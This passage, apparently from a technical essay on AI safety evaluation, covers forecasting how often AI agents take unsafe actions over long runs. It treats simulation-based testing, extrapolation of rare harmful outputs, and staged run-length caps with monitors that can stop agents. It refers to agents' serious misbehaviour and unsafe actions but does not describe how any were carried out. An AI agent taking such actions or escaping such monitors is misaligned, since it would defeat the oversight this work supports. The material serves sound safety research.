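The study also separates errors caused by imperfect simulation from errors caused by using an older model's conversations. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations measures the first. Comparing those results with simulations of GPT-5.4 on the older model's conversations measures the second. Imperfect simulation contributed most to the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Testers who branch from saved runs can make a similar check by comparing the branches with what the original run did in the same hour.

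Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and servers that keep changing. OpenAI used about 120,000 trajectories from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had a second model imitate the tools. Another model then saw pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had no extra help. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result compares two models in simulation, so it doesn't test a forecast against real use.

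The chat study validates a forecast of the rate per turn. Each simulated response is in effect a delayed-entry test one turn long, but the study pools early and late turns and isn't limited to conversations in which the behaviour hadn't yet occurred. It can't show how the hazard changes as a conversation gets longer, or how accurate a forecast remains when runs are a hundred times longer. OpenAI simulates a single response because early experiments with several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a constant rate, a behaviour that rare would still occur in about 5 percent of runs of 10,000 turns.

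### More queries or longer runs

Forecasts can also reach from a small number of tests to a large number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for queries, the separate requests that users send to a model. Most queries in a test set may produce no harmful answer, yet each has some probability p of producing one. The researchers estimate p for every query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Among the most dangerous, the score of the worst query in n follows a nearly straight line:

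ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries, then used the fit to estimate the worst query to expect in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the estimates for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

This hundredfold extrapolation works reasonably well, but it doesn't transfer to a run 100 times longer. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries are drawn independently from the same distribution. The 90,000th query is then no different in kind from the first, and the only unknown is how dangerous the rarest queries are. In a long run, however, what happens in hour 100 depends on the previous 99 hours. The agent setting closest to their assumption is a growing number of unrelated short tasks that each start afresh.

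Estimating p by repeated sampling takes many samples when p is tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) needs 10 to 20 times fewer because it samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each answer by how likely the real model was to give it. The paper uses these estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, but only for single answers. In principle, the method could extend to agent runs by multiplying the weights for successive turns, but over thousands of steps a few runs would probably dominate the result. It might be more practical to estimate p for the next action at many saved states and see how it varies with the run's age.

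### Lengthening runs in stages

Operators can also collect late exposure in deployment itself, by capping monitored runs at a modest length and raising the cap as evidence accumulates. Suppose 100 monitored runs of 30 hours are all clean. The next table compares them with the same 3,000 hours spent on one-hour tests, also all clean:

| Assumed k | Upper limit on 100-hour risk from one-hour tests | From 30-hour runs |
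|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5% | 7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.3 | 33% | 13% |

The longer runs make the limit depend much less on k, and the operator can use them to set the next cap on run length. The 95 percent limit on H(30) is 0.03. If the operator accepts a 10 percent risk per run and thinks k is at most 1.3, the cap can rise to about 79 hours. Another 100 clean runs at that length would allow a cap of about 208 hours. Each stage multiplies the cap by 2.6, so going from 30 hours to 1,000 takes four stages. If unsafe actions occur, the operator updates the piecewise hazard and calculates the next cap from it. The operator should fix the number of runs in each stage in advance.

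The rule would fail if the hazard jumped suddenly, so the longer runs need a monitor that can stop them. If the monitor stops a run, that counts as a competing ending.

Later stages also run at later dates, with different users and tasks. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases, partly because the system's instructions changed. If an operator sees more unsafe actions after raising the cap, a change in the work may therefore be the cause. Assigning different caps at random to similar jobs in the same week would help to separate the effect of the cap from the effect of changes in the work.

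Developers already use similar restricted periods. OpenAI required one for GPT-6 Astra before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, with monitors that can alert staff to stop a run. A schedule for run length would add a cap in hours and a rule for raising it. If the developer retrains the model after an incident, the earlier hours came from a different agent, so the cap should probably come down until the new one has built up its own record.
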